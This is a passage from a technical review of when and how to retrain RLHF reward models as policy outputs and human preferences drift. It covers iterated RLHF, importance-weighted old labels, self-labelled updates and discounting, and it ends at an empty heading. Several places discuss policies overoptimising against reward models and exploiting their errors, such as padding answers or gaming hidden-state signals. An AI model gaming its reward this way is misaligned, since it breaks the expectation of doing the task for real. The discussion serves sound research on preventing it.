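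Models can sometimes be retrained less often with little loss of accuracy. In *Modyn* (2023), retraining a model on yearbook photos every three years instead of every year cut the number of retrainings from 75 to 26 and lowered average accuracy only slightly, to 92.8%. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) studied models that forecast demand for computing capacity. Retraining them in response to detected drift instead of monthly halved the number of retrainings, and errors were lower on half of the data series.

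Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, report a bigger saving on 1.35 million loans. Their rule is to do nothing when the inputs have changed little, consider recalibrating after a moderate change and retrain after a severe one. It cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss of ranking power. But they chose the thresholds using the same nine years of data they tested the rule on, so a bank shouldn't expect to save as much in future. The rule would also be dangerous for a reward model, because it would trigger no action if preferences changed but inputs barely did, however far accuracy had fallen.

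A larger limitation of all these studies is that they test models such as photo classifiers, which, unlike reward models, have no policy training against them and exploiting their errors. Their results are therefore more useful for prompt shift than for output shift, and they give no reason to drop the movement limit during a policy run. Most of the studies also treat labels as free and immediate, whereas a reward model's developer has to pay people for them.

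Dasari also found that the choice of rule hardly mattered if the classifier learned a little from every new label between retrainings. Developers could try this with reward models, but each small update would change what the policy is learning to do and would need checking.

Combining the rules seems safest. A developer can set a movement limit for each policy run, collect labels after each release, and set a maximum age for the reward model in case nothing else prompts a retraining. Alarms can prompt an earlier audit. Dasari suggests testing a simpler combination, a regular schedule with extra retrainings after alarms, but didn't include one in the experiments.

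### How often developers have retrained

The best-known early schedule comes from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. They adopted this iterated RLHF partly because their reward models had too little data on high-scoring answers, and Wolf and colleagues credit them with using it first. Meta's *Llama 2* team also collected labels in weekly batches in 2023, but trained only five successive RLHF versions of the chat model, so it did not produce a new policy every week. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after the initial text-prediction stage, with new preference labels in each.

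Meta updated its chat characters less often. Nie and colleagues developed seven versions between January and July 2024, before the public launch, and released eight more between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one every five weeks. The four batches of preference data from late 2024 were 25, 31 and 41 days apart. The four-week interval in the cost model is similar only by coincidence, since the model's costs are invented. Each release went through a seven-day test on users, which limits how short such a cycle can be.

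Practice in 2026 varies widely. Nvidia reuses an older model's preference data, while Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, completes a training cycle in about five hours.

These schedules don't establish how often to retrain. None of the developers appears to have published a comparison of different intervals, and they may have based their choices as much on annotators' contracts and release dates as on drift. A schedule that suited an early model may also be too frequent later. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, the improvement from each new round of labels shrank after three rounds with most methods. The simulated judges' preferences never changed, though, so a real product might keep benefiting for longer.

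### Meta's test of fresh prompts

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested the value of fresh prompts by training two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a test on users, the policy trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. For comparison, switching to a better reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.52%.

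The test is good evidence that old prompts can limit how much a policy improves, but it didn't measure the value of fresh preference labels or a new reward model. Nie and colleagues describe the older prompts only as coming from earlier versions, so the result doesn't show how much performance is lost for each week that prompts age. The result also combines two kinds of drift. Each prompt is a whole conversation up to the response that the policy has to write, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so fresh prompts contained both newer user requests and replies more like those of the current policy.

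Fresh prompts are much cheaper than fresh labels because a company with users already has prompts in its logs and only needs to filter them for privacy, safety and variety. If refreshing the prompts cost $2,500 and the harm from old prompts grew by $5,000 a week, the best interval would be √(2 × 2,500/5,000), or one week. A developer could then reasonably update the prompts every week and collect new labels once a month.

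## Retraining on the policy's new outputs

A reward model that no longer fits the policy's answers needs training data that resemble those answers. A developer can ask people to label the newest answers, give more weight to old labels that are still relevant, or have the models generate labels. Only new labels from people can show that preferences have changed.

### Iterated RLHF step by step

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole training cycle. In the version that Wolf and colleagues set out, round k goes like this:

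1. The policy from round k − 1 writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose between the answers, which gives label batch k.
3. The developer builds a training set from batches 1 to k.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on that set, starting from the same base model every time.
5. The developer uses the new reward model alone or combines it with earlier ones.
6. The developer chooses the policy's starting parameters and trains it by reinforcement learning.

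Steps 3, 5 and 6 each involve a choice:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Label batches | the newest batch; all batches; an equal sample from each, with the total size held constant |
| Reward models | the newest model; the average or lowest of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy's start | where the last round ended; the initial fine-tuned model; a point in between |

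Keeping old batches of labels can stop retraining from cycling between the same errors. Suppose people like answers of 200 or 300 words best, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per hundred words. Labels on short answers make it add 0.8, so the policy starts to write 300 or 400 words. Labels on those long answers alone would make it subtract 0.8, so the next policy would write short answers and the cycle would repeat. With equal numbers of both kinds of label, the best fit gives length zero weight. Later batches still shift that weight up or down, but by less each time, because each makes up a smaller share of the data.

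Repeated retraining would end at a "performatively stable" reward model, one that stays the same when a developer optimises a policy against it and retrains it on that policy's answers. An existing proof shows that retraining converges to such a model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

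Averaging the scores of successive reward models can preserve the earlier models' errors. Suppose the first two models overrate a padded answer, with scores of 1.3 and 1.1, and the third correctly scores it 0. The average is 0.8, so most of the old error remains. Taking the lowest score removes the error, but a good answer then gets a low score if any one model underrates it.

### Four rounds on small models

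Wolf and colleagues tested these options over four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The researchers ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which they ran with four. That configuration used only the newest labels and the newest reward model, and restarted the policy from the initial fine-tuned model.

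Keeping all the label batches and restarting the policy from the initial model worked best. The advantage over other ways of combining labels was clearest at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats, and the same ranking had already appeared in the second round. Sampling equally from every batch was only slightly better than using the newest batch alone, so keeping all the batches probably helped mostly by providing more labels.

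That benefit may be smaller for a company with plenty of labels. By round four, the reward model that kept everything had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so these experiments covered the range in which extra labels matter most. Keeping everything also takes more computing. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 pairs, compared with 4,000 if they use only the newest batch each time.

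With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of keeping all labels.

The policy's starting point in each round had a large effect. When a policy continued from the end of the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies trained with the same sampling of labels, but restarted from the initial model, improved every round. Long training also makes a policy's answers less varied. Once the answers are nearly identical, reinforcement learning has few differences to reinforce, and new pairs of answers add little useful training data for the reward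 model. Starting from a point between the previous round's start and end gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover.

Restarting policy training throws away whatever the policy had learned, except what the new labels preserve. It also makes old labels more useful, because each new run starts by producing the kinds of answers that the first batch covered, then moves on to those in later batches.

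Gains levelled off after about three rounds, but these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones might level off after fewer or more rounds. The experiment's gold judge never changed, so no label could become false and keeping old batches carried no risk. Where preferences do change, a developer may need to give older labels less weight.

### More information from each new label

Theory also predicts diminishing returns. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that adds one labelled pair per step and refits the reward model to all the labels so far, with an extra regularising term in the loss. The policy's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step roughly halves when the number of labels quadruples. The analysis, like the experiments, assumes that the judge's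 preferences stay fixed.

Labelling only the answers the policy writes can miss the best ones. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) warns that if the policy gives an excellent answer a tiny probability, that answer may never be written and so never labelled. If the probability stays at one in 100,000, a round with 2,000 sampled answers to the prompt has only about a 2% chance of including it.

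Choosing pairs more carefully may save a lot of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that updates the policy and the reward model as labels arrive. The reward model estimates its own uncertainty, which the method uses to choose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched standard RLHF with 200,000 labels collected in advance. They extrapolate that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million labels.

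If a developer's labels cost $2 each, a tenfold saving would cut the price of a batch from $400,000 to $40,000. If labels were the only cost, the best interval in the cost model for retraining on a calendar would then be about a third as long, so the developer would retrain about three times as often and still spend about a third as much on labels.

### Giving old labels new weights

Ackermann and colleagues correct for output shift without any new labels. When they retrain the reward model, they multiply the loss on each old pair by an importance weight, which measures how much more probable the pair has become:

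weight = (P-now(A) × P-now(B)) / (P-then(A) × P-then(B))

P-then is an answer's probability under the policy that wrote the labelled answers, and P-now is its probability under the current policy. The weighted average loss on the old pairs estimates the loss on pairs the current policy would write. This addresses the inconsistency described earlier, where adding labels on the first policy's answers only brings the reward model closer to the wrong fit.

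The full formula also includes the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer A to B. Both cancel only if they haven't changed, so importance weighting doesn't correct for prompt shift or preference change.

Suppose that one answer in ten was long when people labelled 10,000 pairs, and that nine in ten are long now. A long answer has become nine times as probable and a short one a ninth as probable:

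| Pair | Labels | Weight | Weighted count | Square root of weight | New weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 8,100 | 1/81 | 100 | 1/9 | 900 |
| One of each | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Both long | 100 | 81 | 8,100 | 9 | 900 |

The weighted counts in the fourth column match the mix of pairs the current policy would write, 81% of which contain two long answers. But 100 labels now supply 81% of the total weight, so a few careless choices among them could seriously harm the reward model. The effective number of labels is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 152, although people labelled 10,000 pairs.

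Real weights can be far more uneven, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as probable. A pair of such answers would have a weight of about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that doubles when the largest possible weight doubles, and offsetting that takes roughly four times as many labels.

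They therefore flatten the weights by raising each to a power η between 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table use η = 0.5, the square root of each weight. The effective number of labels rises to about 1,300, but pairs of long answers supply only 25% of the weight. Flattening makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it back towards the old policy's answers.

In their language-model experiments, the researchers set η to 0.001, which flattens the weights almost completely. A weight of 81 becomes 1.004, and a pair with e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times the weight of another would count only 4% more. They compare this setting to averaging the probability ratios of single tokens, but for their 106-token answers that average would correspond to an η of about 0.01. They also capped each weight at ten before flattening, which made almost no difference.

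The method also changes the KL penalty, which normally holds the policy near its starting point, where the first reward model is most accurate. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues measure the penalty from the current policy instead, because the new reward model should be more accurate there. Suppose that, compared with the start, an answer is 20 times as probable at retraining and 60 times as probable later. The original penalty would use ln 60, or 4.1, while the new one uses ln(60/20), or 1.1, so the policy can move much further from its starting point.

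### What reweighting achieved

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers that the policy wrote. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and also the win rates, which are the share of answers that beat a reference answer:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
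|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows use one seed each. The gains on summaries are large and consistent, but those on chat are too small to establish with one seed. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a badly tuned baseline, since direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, reached 64.8% with the same policy.

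When GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training data and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a single longer run with the gold model, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so this method seems to level off too. Retraining added little time here, with three stages taking 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary training on the same number of answers.

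Much of the gain may have little to do with the weights. In another comparison on summaries with Pythia 1B, again with one seed, the researchers tested parts of the method separately:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Ordinary, with resets | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are only suggestive because results vary so much between seeds.

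The experiments also lack a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. That comparison matters because the flattened weights were nearly equal. Retraining alone might help, since a second reward model trained on the same labels might make slightly different mistakes that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. Win rates were 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. All beat ordinary training at 64.4%, but there is no clear relation between stronger weighting and better results.

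Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 answers gave better final scores than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that more frequent retraining did worse because of the value function, a network that predicts the expected reward, which the algorithm compares with the reward each answer receives. They reset this network at each retraining, and its predictions stayed inaccurate for about the next 20,000 answers, which is four fifths of a 25,000-answer stage but only a fifth of a 100,000-answer stage.

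They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, the result is little evidence about how often to retrain a reward model in general, because some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the one they used for Pythia 6.9B, have no value function to reset. They also note that more frequent retraining could be better when the whole run is short.

Ackermann and colleagues started each stage from the previous policy, an approach that had failed for Wolf and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ackermann and colleagues' policies had degraded less before each restart. They had 278,496 labelled pairs, reward models with about a billion parameters in most runs and a substantial KL penalty, and their ordinary runs stalled rather than collapsed. Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiments used small reward models, 1,000 labels per round and a KL penalty of almost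 zero. Continuing from the last policy may be safe if the developer stops each round before quality falls.

Importance weighting also requires the developer to know how probable each labelled answer was under the policy that wrote it. Meta's annotators sometimes compared answers from a pool of models, so a developer with such data would need to have recorded which model wrote each answer and kept a copy of each model. Even with this information, weighting cannot help with a kind of answer that is absent from the old data.

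### When the models supply the labels

Several recent methods update the policy and the reward model together, using labels that the models generate. These methods need no human annotators, so only computing power limits how often they can update the reward model.

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against the current reward model, then have the old and new policies answer the same prompts. They label the new policy's answer as the better one, but drop the pair if the current reward model scores the old answer higher by more than one standard deviation. They also stop if no version of the new policy beats the old one at least 60% of the time. The same reward model judges these comparisons, so neither check can catch a mistake it makes consistently.

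*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. R2M updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring answer as the loser. An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

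In Wang and colleagues' method, SAVE, the reward model learns to predict its own average score for each prompt. Training then raises the scores of answers above that prediction and lowers the scores of those below it, using only answers that are far enough from it. Suppose the prediction is 0.5, the minimum distance is 0.85, and four answers score 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. SAVE keeps the first as a good example and the last as a bad one. The minimum distance shrinks during training, so SAVE later includes answers that score closer to the prediction.

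These are the main results, with win rates from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges chatbot answers and the score adjusts for length:

| Method | Reward model's accuracy, before and after | Win rate, fixed and updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | 84.7%, 87.0% (RewardBench) | 47.2%, 54.1% |
| R2M | 72.3%, 78.6% (UltraFeedback) | 28.4%, 34.5% |
| SAVE | 76.0%, 77.3% (average of six benchmarks) | 51.7%, 53.3% |

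The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the experiments used different models, judges and reference answers.

When a reward model labels its own training data, the labels always agree with it. On the carpet question, training on human votes that split 69 to 31 keeps the gap between the two answers' scores at 0.8. If the reward model supplies the labels instead, every label favors answer A, and training keeps widening the gap. At a gap of 2, the reward model would predict that 88% of people prefer A, although people would still split 69 to 31.

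Training on such labels may still help the reward model rank pairs with small gaps if it is usually right about pairs with large ones. The method fails if the reward model is also wrong about pairs with large gaps, and overoptimisation tends to produce such errors. For example, if a policy has learned to pad its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher, R2M would often label the padded answer as the winner. Mutual-Taught would too, because the new policy generated that answer.

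Answer lengths give mixed evidence on whether this happened. Average length grew by 12% on AlpacaEval 2 and 24% on a harder benchmark between the two policy updates in Mutual-Taught. R2M produced shorter answers than ordinary training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overoptimise if run indefinitely.

The reward models' gains are also narrower than the averages suggest. Mutual-Taught's improvement on RewardBench came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Continuing to train on existing preference data alone raised the average to 76.4%. SAVE added at most another 0.9 points, and 0.3 points with a different policy.

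R2M did less well when another team tested it. In the original experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 22.7% to 25.8%. When Wang and colleagues used the same policy with a different reward model and reference, that rate rose from 16.3% to 17.5%, but the win rate without the length adjustment fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. They also tested pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, without hidden states, and the reward model's average accuracy barely changed. They suggest that both answers may be equally good, in which case the reward model has to learn some superficial difference between them.

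In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the hidden states did seem to help. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, self-labelled updates alone raised the win rate from 28.4% to 31.0%, and adding hidden states raised it to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%. But using hidden states makes the reward depend on how the policy processes an answer as well as on the text, which might give the policy a new way to raise its score without writing better answers.

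An older method uses machine-made labels. It groups the policy's answers by meaning and treats an answer from the largest group as the winner. Ackermann and colleagues had to rebuild this method from its description, and it did worse than ordinary training in three of their four comparisons. When the original labels come from people, importance weighting has an advantage over all methods that use machine-made labels, because it changes only how much each original label counts.

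Restarting the policy also helped here. Wang and colleagues used their improved reward model to train a fresh policy, which had a win rate of 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model. Shi and colleagues restarted both models from their base versions for a second round, using the earlier ones only to generate data. Both models continued to improve. Together with the four-round experiments, these results are fairly good evidence for carrying forward the data rather than a heavily optimised policy.

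None of the three methods uses human judgements of the new answers. Human judgement can enter only through the initial reward model's training data and existing test sets. One of SAVE's six benchmarks, PPE Preference, uses people's votes between chatbot answers. The reward model's accuracy on this benchmark rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with one policy and fell to 67.5% with the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human judges would provide stronger evidence.

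If people's preferences changed during training, these methods would keep reinforcing the old ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) examines other ways such loops can fail, which fresh labels alone may not prevent. A developer using self-labelled updates between rounds of human labelling can keep a frozen copy of the original reward model and test the updated one against it, as a bank tests a challenger model. If people's judgments agree more with the frozen copy, the developer can discard the updates.

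## Updating for changed preferences

When only the policy's answers have changed, the old labels are still accurate, and keeping every batch worked best in the four-round experiments. A change in people's preferences makes some old labels wrong, and keeping those labels trains the reward model on preferences people no longer hold.

Suppose 69% of people used to prefer the long answer to the carpet question and only 40% do now. With equal numbers of old and new labels, 54.5% of all labels favour the long answer, so the reward model still ranks it first. The ranking changes only when new labels make up about two thirds of the total, so a developer with 10,000 old labels on such pairs would need about 19,000 new ones.

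There are four ways to avoid waiting that long:

| Remedy | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | asks people about old pairs again | old pairs may no longer resemble the policy's answers |
| Window | drops labels beyond a set age | also drops old labels that are still true |
| Discount | gives older labels less weight | also weakens old labels that are still true |
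| New criteria | rewrites the standard that an AI judge applies | the judge's own habits stay the same |

Each method of updating a reward model can do harm if preferences haven't changed, so a developer should check an anchor set first. If preferences have changed, the developer still has to decide whether to update the model to match them.

### Relabelling old pairs

Relabelling old pairs costs as much per label as labelling new ones, and new pairs also help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's outputs. Relabelling therefore makes most sense for old pairs that still matter, such as those containing a rare kind of answer, or the earliest pairs if the developer restarts the policy each round.

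Updating costs less if the developer knows which labels have changed. Suppose that 1,200 of 10,000 old pairs include an answer with an unrequested warning, and the developer has people relabel 200 of these and 200 of the others. The new labels differ from the old ones on 50% of the pairs with warnings and 32% of the others. Noise alone would produce the 32% if one in five labels is wrong. By the formula for the year-long relabelling study, preferences have reversed on about half of the pairs with warnings.

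The old labels on those 1,200 pairs now match the current preference only half the time, which is no better than a coin flip. The developer can discard them and relabel the pairs for $2,400, at $2 a label. Relabelling all 10,000 pairs would cost $20,000 and is unnecessary, because the old labels on the other 8,800 are as good as new ones.

### Windows and discounts

A discount starts from a time-dependent version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score can depend on the date:

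P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(R(A, t) − R(B, t))

The developer wants today's scores but has labels from many dates. The usual solution is to fit today's scores to all the labels and multiply each label's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = − sum over pairs of γ^age × ln σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

Age is measured in periods, such as weeks, and the newest labels have age 0. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

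With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 periods. If 100 periods each supply the same number of labels, the weights add up to 19.9 and their squares to 10.3. The effective sample size formula for importance weights then gives 19.9²/10.3, or about 39, so the 100 batches the developer paid for carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

A window of 39 periods has the same effective number of batches as the discount, and its labels are almost the same age on average (19 periods, compared with 18.4). Under steady drift, the choice between them hardly matters. After a sudden change, old labels lose weight faster at first with the discount, but they keep some weight for longer. Twenty periods after the change, old labels have 49% of the weight in the window and 35% with the discount. After 40 periods, they have no weight in the window but still have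 12% with the discount. If the developer knows the date of the change, for instance because it rewrote the labelling guidelines that day, dropping the affected labels from before that date is better than either method.

Windows and discounts both require dated labels. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF datasets available for analysis typically contain a prompt, the candidate answers and a label. A developer that merges such a dataset with its own may not know how old the labels are.

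### Choosing a discount factor

A low γ makes the estimate noisy because few labels count, and a high γ makes it stale. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people now prefer short answers on some type of question. It collects 20 labels a week for 100 weeks, and the true share, which stays fairly close to 50%, moves by 0.3 percentage points a week. The errors, in percentage points, are then:

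| γ | Effective batches | Error from staleness | Error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

(Staleness is the average age of the weighted labels times 0.3. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.)

The best γ here is between 0.8 and 0.9, but that assumes the share moves by 0.3 points a week, which is fast. If it moved by 1.7 points a year, like support for same-sex marriage, the combined error would be 2.0 points with no discount and 1.9 with γ = 0.95, so two years of labels would hardly need discounting.

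*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found the same trade-off in a related problem, estimating how hard each training prompt is for a policy that keeps improving. Performance dropped significantly when the method stopped discounting old results. It also suffered when the method used only the newest results, because the estimates became unstable.

There is another reason to avoid very low values of γ with reward models. A reward model starts out as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. The researchers had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom"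 highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

In one set of training runs, which used 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between reward models built on Gemma and those built on Llama. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed at that point. If effective labels are the right comparison, a developer with 100,000 labels and a γ of 0.95 has only 39,000 effective labels, and the base model's leanings may partly shape the reward model's preferences. The runs used small models (2 to 3 billion parameters) and tested only a few values, so the 100,000-pair threshold is a rough guide.

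### Discounting in direct preference optimisation

Son and colleagues tested discounting with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Solving for the score gives

score = β × ln(P(answer) / P-start(answer)) + a constant for the prompt

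The constant cancels in the gap between two scores, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(P(winner)/P-start(winner)) − β × ln(P(loser)/P-start(loser)))

Son and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, predicting that 69% of people prefer answer A to answer B requires a reward gap of 0.8, so the policy has to make A about 3,000 (e⁸) times more probable relative to B than it was at the start. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), multiplies each pair's loss by γ^age.

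They also prove a bound on regret, the expected reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for today's preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of labels and B limits how far the true parameters move over the whole period. For a fixed B, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard results for unchanging preferences need only four times as many.

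The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes labels from every period. It also assumes that B is a known constant, and the recommended discount depends on it:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where T is the number of periods. In Son and colleagues' toy experiment, with eight parameters and 100 periods, B is about 3.1 and the formula gives a γ of 0.94. Nobody knows B for real people. If preferences keep changing at the same pace, B grows with time, and the bound no longer shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate.

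In the toy experiment, preferences stayed constant for 33 periods, changed over the next 33 and then stayed constant again. With discounting, accuracy was above 80% for any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97. With windows, accuracy was more sensitive to the window's length. The best window covered exactly the last stable stretch, whose length a developer wouldn't normally know, and it still took more training steps than discounting to reach the same accuracy.

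For tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Son and colleagues built three kinds of dataset with 100 periods each:

| Source of the pairs | Early labels | Late labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world issues | answers from the US | answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | gradual |
| UltraFeedback, chatbot answers | one reward model | another reward model | sudden, in period 51, 66 or 81 |
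| Helpful-Harmless, chatbot answers | a helpfulness score | a safety score | sudden or gradual |

NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO when the change was strong and came late. If every preference reverses in period 81, only 20% of the labels are up to date, so ordinary training learns the old preferences. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 gives those labels 65% of the weight. Under gradual change, its lead was nearly 10 points on the survey questions and over 10 on Helpful-Harmless. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well, which suggests that a mild discount does little harm when labels are plentiful.

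These experiments show that discounting works after a large change in preferences, but they give little evidence of how often it would help in practice. On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO was no better than DPO until preferences had reversed on more than 70% of the pairs. For the survey data, the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. If people had reversed their preference on one pair in nine, a model that had learned only the old preferences would lose just 11 percentage points of accuracy.

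In the experiments with sudden changes on Helpful-Harmless, Son and colleagues also used the date of the change to set γ:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − period of the change)

For a change in period 81, this gives a γ of 0.76, which reduces the weight of every earlier label to less than half a percent. A developer who knew the date of the change could simply delete those labels. The method doesn't require knowing the date, since the experiments on the survey questions and UltraFeedback used a fixed γ of 0.95. But the Helpful-Harmless results for sudden changes are probably better than a developer could expect without knowing it.

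Newer work still tends to simulate preference change. *PEARL* (2026) presents a method for forgetting selectively when only some users change their preferences. In one test, a formula gradually reversed the preferences of 75% of users over three rounds of training, and the method ended 3.6 points ahead of a "greedy" competitor. Selective forgetting is a sensible aim for reward models too, since labels on whether a sum is right should stay valid longer than labels on tone.

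### Labels with real dates

In the kidney study, real people made choices on different days. Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting suits people whose views have actually changed, while methods designed for noisy labels suit people who answer inconsistently. Discounting an inconsistent person's older labels would leave fewer labels without making the rest more accurate. The distinction matters because models fitted to individual participants had error rates 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

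A much larger set of dated labels comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Restricting the analysis to these pairs removes the biggest source of change in leaderboard data, although the answers can still vary, unlike those in an anchor set.

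For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

The trend persisted when Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves (+1.90 points a month), so it didn't come only from changes in who voted. However, the log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. The trend also persisted after they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but the log contains no text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that it didn't record.

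For reward models, the result suggests that a choice between two answers stays valid longer than a rating of one answer, such as a thumbs-up or a quality score. A developer who pools thumbs-up clicks from two years, or keeps only training examples above a fixed rating, is mixing different standards. Pairwise labels can also go out of date. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, although on few votes, and a steady overall share can hide opposite changes on different kinds of answer. If half of the voters came to want warmer answers and the other half cooler ones, the stronger model might win as often as before.

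Absolute verdicts are also easier to correct for changes in how strict judges are. For each of 18 unchanged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly trend in "both are bad" votes from the other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could do the same by having judges regularly rate a few saved answers. If the rejection rate rose from 15% to 23% for the saved answers and from 12% to 21% for the current policy's answers, stricter judging would account for about eight of the current policy's nine points.

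*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) avoids the problem by turning scores into comparisons. A person scores an AI system while watching it act, and the method compares only scores from the same short window, on the assumption that the person's standard is steady during that time. Ten scores in a window give 45 comparisons. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as no preference.

### Changing written criteria

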